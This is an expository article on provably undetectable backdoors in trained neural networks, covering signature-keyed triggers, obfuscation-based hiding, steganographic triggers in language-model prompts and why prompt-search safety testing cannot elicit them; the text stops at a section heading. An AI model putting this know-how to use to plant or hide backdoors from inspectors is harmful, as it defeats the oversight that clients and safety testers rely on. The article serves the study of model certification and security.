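# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and the limits of certifying trained neural networks

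## What a backdoor is, and what it means for one to be undetectable

A neural network computes its outputs from many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. A backdoor is a hidden property of the network that lets anyone with a secret, the backdoor key, change the network's output on inputs of their choice. The keyholder does this by making a small change to an ordinary input, and the altered input is called a trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors experimentally since 2017, and for the first few years the only evidence that a backdoor was well hidden was that existing detectors missed it. In 2022, four computer scientists proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient inspection, and that in certain simple networks this is true even when the inspector can read every weight. Their proofs rely on the same kind of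 assumption as the security of encrypted messages.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, provides the usual illustration. A bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and answers "approve" or "refuse". Before relying on the classifier, the bank tests it on held-out data, which are past applications not used in training. Ten thousand applications are enough to estimate the error rate to within about a percentage point. But the company may have built the classifier so that a certain change to the last digits of the requested amount always produces an approval, and it may be selling that change to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. If one ordinary application in a trillion happens to trigger this backdoor, ten thousand tests have about a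 one in a hundred million chance of including such an application. The bank therefore learns how accurate the classifier is on ordinary applications, but almost nothing about how it treats applications that have been deliberately altered.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues turn the story into definitions with three algorithms, all of which have to run in a reasonable time.

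**Train**, the honest procedure, draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs $-1$ or $1$. It uses random numbers, for instance to choose the initial weights, so two runs on the same data generally give different networks. Train therefore defines a probability distribution over networks, and a clean network is one draw from it.

**Backdoor** is the dishonest procedure. It has the same access to data, and it returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key.

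**Activate** takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a trigger $x'$ within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$ that has the opposite label, so $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. For networks that output a number between $-1$ and $1$, the keyholder chooses $-1$ or $1$, and Activate returns a trigger whose output is close to that value.

Nothing so far requires the backdoor to be hidden. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe a crude one. The backdoored model checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a password. If they do, it gives the answer specified by the neighbouring bits; otherwise it behaves like the original. Anyone who can read the code can find the password there, but someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers has to guess it. If the password is a random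 string of 128 bits, a billion billion guesses succeed with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient inspector who can only query a network can tell whether Backdoor or Train produced it. It is *white-box undetectable* if the same holds for efficient inspectors who can see the whole network, including its weights. Both terms describe the inspector's access here, although elsewhere in the security literature they often describe the attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker notion for inspectors who see only averages such as the error rate. The bank was in roughly that position after its held-out test.

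Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that the two main definitions correspond to two reasons for outsourcing. A client without expertise accepts any kind of model and tries it out. A client with expertise but too little computing power can prescribe the architecture and training procedure, then inspect the delivered weights. One would expect the second client to be much safer.

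### Telling two distributions apart

"Can tell" needs a precise meaning. Hand the inspector, an algorithm $A$, one network, drawn either from Train or from Backdoor, and let it output 1 when it judges the network to be backdoored. Its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|.$$

An inspector that flags 53% of backdoored networks and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.03. An inspector that flags every network has an advantage of zero, even though it catches every backdoor.

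Two distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient inspector has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter $n$, a number that the designer can raise to make the secret harder to find. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^3$ is not. At $n=100$ the first is about $8\times10^{-31}$ and the second is one in a million; at $n=1000$ they are about $10^{-301}$ and one in a billion. The definition uses polynomials because an efficient inspector can make up for a polynomially small advantage by examining more networks. An inspector with advantage $1/n^3$ who could examine about $n^6$ networks from the same supplier would be fairly sure whether the supplier was honest, and $n^6$ is still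 a polynomial. If the advantage were $2^{-n}$, no polynomial number of networks would be enough. However, the definition only describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network of a given size until someone works out how hard the underlying problem is at that size.

Total variation distance drops the restriction to efficient inspectors. For two distributions with densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ it is

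$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_1,\rho_0)=\tfrac12\int|\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)|\,dx,$$

and it equals the largest advantage that any inspector, however powerful, can reach from one sample. Take a fair die and a loaded one that shows six a quarter of the time and each other face with probability 3/20. The differences are 1/12 for the six and 1/60 for each of the other five faces. They add up to 1/6, and half of that is 1/12. The best strategy after a single roll is to say "loaded" on a six, and its advantage is indeed $1/4-1/6=1/12$.

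Two distributions can be almost perfectly distinguishable under one notion and indistinguishable under the other. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. If it turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings. An inspector with unlimited time could list them all, check whether a given string is on the list, and almost never be wrong, so the total variation distance from true randomness is at least $1-2^{-128}$. Yet if the generator is secure, no efficient inspector does noticeably better than guessing. Most known undetectable backdoors rely on this gap between what an inspector could detect with unlimited time and what an efficient inspector can detect.

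A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if the distributions of clean and backdoored networks are close. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs one. If the distance between the distributions is $\epsilon$ and the clean network is 99% accurate, then the backdoored one is at least $99\%-\epsilon$ accurate, and no amount of computing power gives an inspector an advantage above $\epsilon$. The paper's definition only requires $\epsilon$ to shrink towards zero, which is weaker than requiring it to be negligible. The definition is therefore stricter than the computational one in allowing inspectors unlimited computing power, but looser in how much advantage it allows them.

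### Undetectable relative to what

All these definitions compare two distributions: the networks produced by Backdoor and those produced by Train. An individual network can contain a backdoor, but undetectability is a property of the pair of procedures. It could not be defined for a single network, because for any one file of weights there is a trivial program that flags exactly that file and nothing else. Such a program detects that particular backdoored network perfectly but is useless against the next one the attacker produces.

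Every theorem in this area is therefore about undetectability with respect to a given training procedure, and its significance depends heavily on which procedure is chosen. One could trivially obtain a perfectly undetectable backdoor by declaring Backdoor itself the standard way of training and throwing away the key. The real results are much more substantial, but they differ in which networks count as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain black-box undetectability for any training procedure. For white-box undetectability they need particular procedures, chiefly random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer and leaves the first layer of weights at its random initial values. Kalavasis and colleagues also allow any training method, provided that the honest supplier obfuscates the network before release, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function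 while its code hides how.

That last condition greatly limits the theorem. A bank that expects an ordinary network and receives an obfuscated one can immediately see that something is odd, and the theorem gives the attacker no guarantee against that bank. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the honest models are contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, in which the malicious model is an obfuscated program that no natural training algorithm would output. The complaint seems fair, because how worrying a white-box theorem is depends on how common its version of Train is in practice.

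### Backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

Networks make strange mistakes that nobody planted. An adversarial example is a real input with a small change, chosen so that the network gets it wrong although a person would see no difference. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that the same altered images often fool other networks, including ones trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple, fast method for making such inputs. The problem persists. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists image classifiers from a public benchmark of robust models, and one of them drops from 79.1% to 53.1% accuracy once an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255.

 

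A planted backdoor is supposed to differ from natural adversarial examples in who can use it and how much it has to change the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can search for adversarial examples, but making a backdoor trigger requires the key. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a change of about $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples, where $d$ is the number of input values, with about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for their triggers, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. Ignoring constants, with $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the changes are 100 for adversarial examples and about 2.5 for triggers.

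Both differences are less certain than they look. The $\sqrt d$ comes from a geometric argument that a random point in $d$ dimensions very probably lies within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ of the boundary between the two labels. This is an upper bound, and natural adversarial examples may well lie closer. Bogdanov and colleagues point out, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that for the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the keyholder. So having a secret key doesn't guarantee an advantage over everyone else.

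When Train is robust, meaning that clean networks have no adversarial examples, only the keyholder can efficiently find adversarial examples in the backdoored network. If an outsider could also find one efficiently, they could use the same method to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, which white-box undetectability rules out.

### From detection contests to proofs

Before 2022, and largely since, research on hidden backdoors has been a contest in which one group publishes an attack, another publishes a detector that catches it, and a third publishes an attack that evades the detector. The largest organised version was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers trained collections of clean and backdoored networks, kept the test sets secret, and ran the competing teams' detectors on those sets.

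*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results for backdoor detectors. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from backdoored networks perfectly. The testers then tried the same detectors on a dozen models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case performance dropped to roughly that of random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change had little effect. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean networks that had learned trigger-like shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass.

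The published literature is even harder to interpret. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. They evaluated more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small and easy image collections, while only about 20% of the papers used the harder ImageNet-1K.

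A record like this cannot settle whether detection is possible in principle. A detector may catch a backdoor only because the attack was weak, and a backdoor that escapes the known detectors might still be caught by one nobody has thought of yet. "It reminds me of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography," Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine, referring to a time when cryptographers built systems that seemed to work but had no theory of why.

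The 2022 paper uses proof by reduction, a method from cryptography. Such a proof shows that any efficient detector, including those nobody has written yet, could be used as part of an algorithm that solves a problem cryptographers believe is intractable. Decades of failure to solve that problem are then evidence that no such detector exists. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the problem is hard, and the networks have to be simple enough to reason about.

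### Certificates, and two kinds of claim

If inspection can fail in this way, the bank may want stronger evidence than a detector's failure to find a backdoor. A certificate is a checkable object or computed result offered as grounds for a claim about a network's behaviour. A proof-based certificate comes from a sound certifier, a procedure that never approves a network for which the claim is false, though it may reject networks for which the claim is true. An estimate-based certificate comes from a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a quantity, such as an error rate, from the network's structure. By default, the estimator assumes no structure beyond what it has taken into account, and it revises its estimate when someone points out more. A single wrong approval proves that a certifier is not sound, but an inaccurate estimate may still have been reasonable given the structure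 the estimator had taken into account.

Either kind of certificate can concern typical inputs or all inputs, and backdoors affect the two very differently. The ordinary measure of a classifier's quality is its average loss over the data distribution,

$$\ell_{\mathcal D}(h)=\mathbf E_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\ell(h(X),Y)\right],$$

which, if each mistake costs 1, is just the error rate. The robust loss lets an adversary replace each application $X$ with the worst member of $N(X)$, the set that holds $X$ and its permitted small alterations, before the classifier answers:

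$$R(h)=\mathbf E\left[\max_{x'\in N(X)}\ell(h(x'),Y)\right].$$

The first claim is about typical applications. The second still averages over applicants, but for each applicant it covers every permitted alteration, however rare.

Suppose a loan classifier errs on 1% of applications and has no adversarial examples, so its average loss and robust loss are both 0.01. A backdoored version has the same error rate, but every application has a trigger within the permitted distance. The adversary can use the trigger to make the classifier err on any application it would have classified correctly, and can leave the rest unchanged. The average loss is still 0.01, but the robust loss is 1. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to the robust training procedure, no efficient examination of the weights can reliably tell the two networks apart.

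## Backdoors opened by a digital signature, and hiding them with obfuscation

The backdoor that is easiest to prove results about leaves the original classifier unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues add a smaller network beside it that checks every input for a secret pattern, and a switch at the end that replaces the classifier's answer when the pattern is present. Their first theorem covers every kind of model, because an attacker can add these parts to a finished model without the training data, however the model was trained.

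### A checksum as the trigger

The warm-up version uses no cryptography. The attacker divides the $d$ input values into $n$ groups and picks secret random bits $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The added network counts the nonnegative values in each group. Group $i$ passes if the count is odd and $v_i=1$, or if the count is even and $v_i=0$. When every group passes, the switch outputs the sign of the input value at a position the attacker chose in advance, instead of the classifier's answer.

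Suppose nine values fall into three groups with signs $(+,-,+)$, $(+,+,-)$ and $(-,-,+)$. The groups contain 2, 2 and 1 plus signs, so their parities are 0, 0 and 1. If the secret is 1, 0, 1, only the first group fails to match, and flipping the sign of any one value in it opens the backdoor. In general, the keyholder needs at most one flip per group and one more to set the answer, so at most $n+1$ values change, and only in sign. An untampered input opens the backdoor by chance with probability $2^{-n}$. That is one in eight here, but Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an $n$ of about 2,000, in inputs with far more values than that.

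This simple construction is already black-box undetectable, and proving this requires no unproven assumptions. The backdoored network gives the same output as the clean one on every input that fails the check, and the probability that any of $q$ queries passes is at most $q/2^n$.

It has two other weaknesses. Anyone who inspects the added network can read the secret bits. Someone who knows the groups can also work out the bits by computing the parities of a single trigger. Someone who doesn't know the groups needs more triggers, but the check is a set of $n$ linear equations in the signs, which ordinary linear algebra can recover from enough varied triggers. In the loan story, a customer who had bought some approvals could start selling approvals to others.

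### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to sign a message. The third, Verify, uses the verification key to accept or reject a message with its supposed signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the signing key can make one. Even an attacker who has the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as they like has only a negligible chance of efficiently producing a valid message-signature pair that they did not receive.

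The backdoored network contains Verify and the public key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input bits into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. Nearly everything is in $w$, the single bit $y$ encodes the answer the attacker wants, and the last $n$ bits, $\sigma$, have room for a signature. With $h$ as the original classifier and $vk$ as the verification key, the backdoored one is

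$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept},\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the keyholder sets $y$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature over $\sigma$. At most $n+1$ bits change, so the new input is within Euclidean distance $\sqrt{n+1}$ of the original.

Suppose that signatures have 20 bits and that each message has exactly one valid signature. A random ending then has about a one-in-a-million chance of being valid. The bank's ten thousand test applications would have a 1% chance of including a trigger, and an inspector could find one by trying all million endings of a single application. With 256 bits, the probability that a random ending is valid falls to $2^{-256}$, or about $9\times10^{-78}$. A machine that tried a billion billion endings every second for ten billion years would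 succeed with a probability of about $3\times10^{-42}$. Blind guessing is rarely the best attack on a signature scheme, so designers choose the sizes according to the best attack they know. If that attack takes $2^{128}$ steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps every second needs about ten trillion years.

The signature also has to fit into the input without anyone noticing. A 256-bit signature takes up about 77 decimal digits, and a form with a name, an age, an income, an address and a loan amount does not have 77 unimportant digits. The bank is therefore a poor example for this construction, and images suit it much better. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, and the keyholder could store the signature and the answer bit in the lowest bits of 257 of them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) has since extended signature backdoors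 to image classifiers.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers can build a secure signature scheme from any one-way function. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and *non-replicable*, which roughly means that seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones.

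The proof of undetectability shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also forge a signature. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer on every input that does not contain a valid signature, so an inspector who can tell them apart must at some point submit an input that does contain one. A forger can run the inspector's algorithm and answer its queries, because running $\tilde h$ takes only the verification key. The forger applies Verify to each query and keeps the first one that passes. That query contains a forged signature, which the scheme's security rules out.

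This argument holds even if the weights are public, because they contain only the verification key, and the signature scheme stays secure when everyone knows that key. Even someone with full access to both networks therefore cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ. For the same reason, the backdoor does not noticeably reduce accuracy. If the two networks disagreed on one ordinary input in a million, someone could efficiently forge signatures by drawing a few million ordinary inputs.

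The checksum backdoor was already black-box undetectable. Using a signature also stops anyone who reads the weights from finding a trigger and stops customers from reselling access to the backdoor.

The exact definition of non-replicability compares a buyer, who has the backdoored network and can order triggers for as many inputs as she likes, with an outsider who has only the network. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the network classifies differently, and the buyer may not reuse a trigger she ordered. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy of the buyer, the outsider has an efficient strategy that succeeds almost as often. Goldwasser and colleagues make the definition comparative because most networks have natural adversarial examples, which the buyer could find without the triggers. They forbid reuse because the buyer could otherwise pair an old trigger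 with a slightly different ordinary input and present the pair as new.

The signature backdoor meets this definition because the outsider can simulate the whole trade. He generates his own pair of keys, replaces the network's verification key with his own, and runs the buyer's strategy on the result, using his signing key to make the backdoored inputs she orders. The pair of inputs she ends up with cannot contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore be an ordinary adversarial example of the underlying classifier, which works equally well in the network he started with. Because a second signature for an already signed message would count as a new trigger, this step needs strong unforgeability, which rules out such signatures too.

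If the training procedure is robust, the backdoored network's only adversarial examples are those that the signature creates. Without the signing key, no one can then efficiently find any that the keyholder has not already shared, even with access to all the weights.

### Why a reader of the weights can see the verifier

Someone inspecting the network can notice that something is wrong more easily than they can find a trigger. Any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be rewritten as a neural network of the same depth, and Verify is built into the weights this way, but the result does not look like something training would produce. An inspector would see a block of units that act as exact logic gates, run beside the classifier without contributing to its ordinary answers, and feed a switch at the output. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) describe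 the verifier as easy to discover for anyone who can inspect the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues make the block less conspicuous by lengthening the signature to include a record of every step of its own verification. Checking it then takes many small tests, each on a few bits, and one large AND, so the verifier has a fixed depth and need not make a deep network deeper. Four layers are enough for a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They think these networks look more natural, but could not prove them undetectable.

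Further training usually leaves this kind of backdoor in place, as Goldwasser and colleagues also show. But if an inspector sees the verifier, the bank can remove it by hand or refuse the network, even if the inspector doesn't understand it. The attacker therefore has to hide the mechanism itself for the backdoor to survive inspection of the weights.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The obvious remedy is obfuscation. Ideal obfuscation would turn a program into a *virtual black box*, meaning that whatever someone could efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, they could also compute by querying the program. If the supplier obfuscated every network in this way, seeing the weights would give no advantage over querying the network, so a black-box undetectable backdoor would also be white-box undetectable. However, Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for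 all programs. Roughly, they construct programs that output a secret when given a working copy of their own code, which someone with the obfuscated code can supply but someone limited to queries cannot.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, usually written iO. An obfuscator of this kind is an efficient algorithm that preserves what a circuit computes and satisfies

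$$|C_0|=|C_1|\ \text{ and }\ C_0(x)=C_1(x)\text{ for every }x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad iO(C_0)\approx iO(C_1),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of gates and $\approx$ means computationally indistinguishable. For example, "$a$ AND ($b$ AND $c$)" and "($a$ AND $b$) AND $c$" have two gates each and always agree. After obfuscation, no efficient inspector can tell which of the two the programmer started from.

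Indistinguishability obfuscation is easy to achieve with unlimited time, as *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) notes. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Equivalent circuits of equal size then give identical outputs, so the output doesn't reveal which of them was the original. Doing something comparable in a reasonable time is hard.

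Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient iO is the best possible obfuscator, a result that *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) mentions. This explains why cryptographers value iO even though its definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret will be hidden. Suppose a disguised version of a program hides a fact about it. The disguised and plain versions compute the same function, so once they have the same size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable. Obfuscating the plain version with iO therefore hides that fact too.

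Goldwasser and colleagues considered applying indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to their signature backdoor and concluded that its guarantees are "not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". Those guarantees cover only circuits that agree on every input, and the backdoored classifier differs from the clean one on inputs where a valid signature changes the output. Nobody without the key can find such an input, but the guarantees don't apply if even one exists. They thought that obfuscation might still make the backdoor harder to remove without breaking the classifier. They left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

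### A lock that may have no key

Kalavasis and colleagues get around this obstacle by inserting a third circuit between the clean one and the backdoored one. This circuit contains the backdoor's machinery, but no input can activate it.

One rejected design shows what the attacker needs. The supplier puts a logical formula into the network, and anyone who enters an assignment that satisfies it can take control. A malicious supplier uses a satisfiable formula, while an honest one uses a formula that cannot be satisfied. Telling the two kinds of formula apart is hard in the worst case, but the particular formula a supplier picks may be easy. For any fixed satisfiable formula, there is also a trivial program with a satisfying assignment already written into it. The attacker therefore needs a way to generate problems at random so that, for nearly all of them, it is hard to tell whether a solution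 exists.

A pseudorandom generator provides one. Let $G$ stretch a seed of $\lambda$ bits to $2\lambda$ bits. The attacker divides the input into $x_C$, which carries the content, and two small parts that can change without anyone caring, $p$ for a seed and $\sigma$ for a signature. For any string $r$ of $2\lambda$ bits, define

$$C_r(x_C,p,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x_C) & \text{if } G(p)=r \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(vk,x_C,\sigma)=\text{accept},\\ C(x_C) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

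Here $C$ is the clean circuit and $\hat C$ is the circuit the attacker wants the network to run instead, such as one that always approves the loan. The attacker draws a secret seed $s$, sets $r=G(s)$ and obfuscates $C_r$. The seed and the signing key together form the backdoor key.

Now suppose that $r$ is a truly random string instead. Since the generator can reach only a tiny fraction of such strings, with probability at least $1-2^{-\lambda}$ no seed gives $r$. The condition $G(p)=r$ then never holds. The machinery is dead weight, and $C_r$ computes exactly the same function as $C$. The proof puts the circuits in a row:

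$$iO(C)\;\approx\;iO(C_r)\text{ with } r \text{ random}\;\approx\;iO(C_r)\text{ with } r=G(s).$$

The first step uses only the definition of iO, because the two circuits agree on every input. The second step uses the generator's security. If an inspector noticed a difference there, we could tell random strings from generated ones by plugging the string into $C_r$, obfuscating the circuit, and asking the inspector. To tell the clean network from the backdoored one, an inspector would have to do noticeably well at one of the two steps, and the assumptions rule out both. For $\lambda=128$, the chance that a random $r$ happens to have a seed is at most $3\times10^{-39}$.

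The first step relies on iO, which guarantees indistinguishability only for circuits of equal size. $C_r$ is larger than $C$ because it also contains a generator, a verifier and a copy of $\hat C$. The honest supplier therefore has to pad the clean circuit with idle gates before obfuscating it, up to at least the size a backdoored one would need.

The signature stops anyone who has seen one trigger from making others, which would otherwise be possible because every trigger contains the same seed $s$. It plays no part in hiding the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues also say that non-replicability depends on the obfuscation, because without it a reader of the network could see the secret signing key. This seems to be a mistake, since their formula contains only the public verification key, which does not help anyone forge a signature.

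### From networks to circuits and back

Obfuscators work on circuits of logic gates, but neural networks compute with real numbers, so Kalavasis and colleagues translate between the two. An honest supplier trains a network, translates it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and translates the result back into a network. An attacker does the same but plants the backdoor in the circuit just before obfuscating it.

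Converting a network to a circuit mostly involves rounding. The circuit keeps the first $k$ binary digits of each input value and carries out the network's arithmetic with gates. If the network's output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any input value, rounding changes the output by at most $L/2^k$. With $L=100$ and $k=32$, that is about $2\times10^{-8}$.

Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because the usual networks are continuous functions and reading a binary digit is discontinuous. For example, a number's first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 as the number passes one half. A network can imitate the jump with a very steep slope, but it gives nonsense for inputs that fall on the slope. The solution, adapted from work on the complexity of gradient descent, is to evaluate the circuit on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of the input, where $n$ is now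 the number of input values. The shifts are small enough that each value falls on a slope in at most one copy, so more than half of the copies are read correctly. The network outputs the median of all the results, which therefore lies within the range of the results from correctly read copies.

Both suppliers use the same efficient translation, so it doesn't help an inspector tell their networks apart. Any test that separated the final networks would also separate the obfuscated circuits, because an inspector could translate the circuits and then run the test.

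The backdoored circuit treats only the first $k'$ binary digits of each value as content, and the trigger sits in the digits after them. A trigger therefore changes each value by at most $2^{-k'}$. With $k'=16$, that is about 0.000015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can make the change as small as they like by adding digits, provided the bank's system passes them all to the network.

### Language models

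A language model's prompt has no insignificant digits in which to hide bits, because it is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and changing a token changes the text. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits inside an innocent-looking text so that a program can read it out again. The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It extracts the hidden bits from each prompt, applies $G$ to them, and runs the malicious model if the result equals $r$. The same proof as before shows that obfuscation hides this arrangement.

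Most of the remaining difficulty is in the steganography. The formal definition requires only that the hidden bits can be recovered from the altered prompt, not that the text still reads naturally. The paper gives the example of a dictionary of common typos, in which a correct spelling stands for 0 and a misspelling for 1. A seed of 128 random bits would need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelt, and hardly anyone would take that for normal typing. Better methods of hiding bits in text exist, but the paper does not build one into the attack.

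The language-model version also has no signature, so anyone who sees one trigger can make others. With images, an attacker can sign the important digits of the pixel values and put the signature in the unimportant ones. Text has no such division, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how non-replicability should be defined.

### What the result assumes and what it would cost

Under the theorem, a backdoor is undetectable only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too. In the conference version of the paper, Kalavasis and colleagues call it "unlikely" that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures. For example, if training involves no randomness and the client has the data, there is exactly one correct file of weights, so a client who can repeat the training can detect any change by comparing the two files.

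The paper gives two reasons companies might adopt obfuscated networks: obfuscation keeps a model's workings secret, and a company that hands out an obfuscated model no longer has to answer customers' queries on its own machines. At present, companies that want this secrecy keep the weights to themselves. Their customers then have only query access, so the plain signature backdoor is already undetectable to them. Obfuscation matters when a supplier hands over the weights but does not want anyone to understand them. The theorem makes precise how much ability to inspect the network a client gives up by accepting it in this form.

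The computational overhead of iO is a more immediate obstacle. In theory iO is efficient, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit and the security parameter, but the polynomials have been very large. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, an analysis of one early line of constructions put the size of the obfuscated program at the order of $s^{10.92}$ for a program of size $s$, and then improved it to $s^5$. Ignoring constants, a circuit of a thousand gates would grow to $6\times10^{32}$ gates in the first case and $10^{15}$ in the second. Newer methods scale nearly linearly with the combined size of the circuit and a short proof that the two circuits being compared are equivalent. They are unlikely to help here, because the equivalence in the backdoor proof depends on a random string lying outside the range of a generator, and there is no general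 reason to expect a short proof of that.

Working code for iO is at a very early stage. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a podcast newsletter about the Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation, welcomes the team's first attempts at an implementation but calls truly practical iO "still a long ways off". The 2026 roadmap from PSE, the group the team belongs to, set a target of circuits with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter. It describes this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables, which list every possible input with its output. By comparison, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, tiny by current standards, has 24,576 bits. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, still call iO impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as a "heavy cryptographic hammer".

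The security assumptions behind iO are also less settled than those behind signatures. Kalavasis and colleagues rely on a 2021 breakthrough by Jain, Lin and Sahai, who built iO from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out that these constructions are insecure against quantum computers. In one prominent line of work on replacements, earlier proposals either lacked a proof from a self-contained assumption or relied on new lattice assumptions that other researchers then attacked successfully. This matters to an attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden for decades, because the bank can keep the weights and examine them again later. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether something weaker than iO would be enough.

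None of this refutes the theorem that arbitrary networks can, in principle, hide a backdoor from someone who reads their weights. But for now, nobody can obfuscate a network of any useful size in this way.

### Triggers that nobody can elicit

A backdoor can have some of this protection without obfuscation. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, by compiling cryptographic functions into modules of the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

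Eliciting a backdoor means finding an input that triggers it, and the signature construction of 2022 already prevented this for classifiers. This matters because much safety testing of language models consists of searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour. Such a search fails against a backdoor of this kind, however cleverly the testers use the weights to guide it. They may still be able to notice that part of the network looks like a compiled program, and reject the model without learning what that part was for.

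## Backdoors planted in the random weights of a one-layer network

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, an attacker needs weights with no expected pattern. Some training procedures produce such weights by filling the first layer with random numbers and never adjusting them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can draw these numbers from a distribution with a secret regularity and then run the rest of the training as prescribed. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient inspector can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

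### A first layer that nobody trains

The main construction concerns random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It is a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input according to its similarity to known examples. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ units. For each unit, Train draws a vector $g_i$ of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a phase $b_i$ between 0 and 1. The unit then computes

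$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. One can picture a clock hand that turns as the input changes. The number in the inner brackets counts its turns. The cosine depends only on where the hand ends up, so whole turns make no difference.

The classifier takes a weighted vote of the units:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\right).$$

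Train learns only the output weights $w_i$ from the data, and it may use any method for separating two classes with a linear rule. The first layer is supposed to be random noise, so an inspector can only compare it with other random noise.

### Noise with a hidden period

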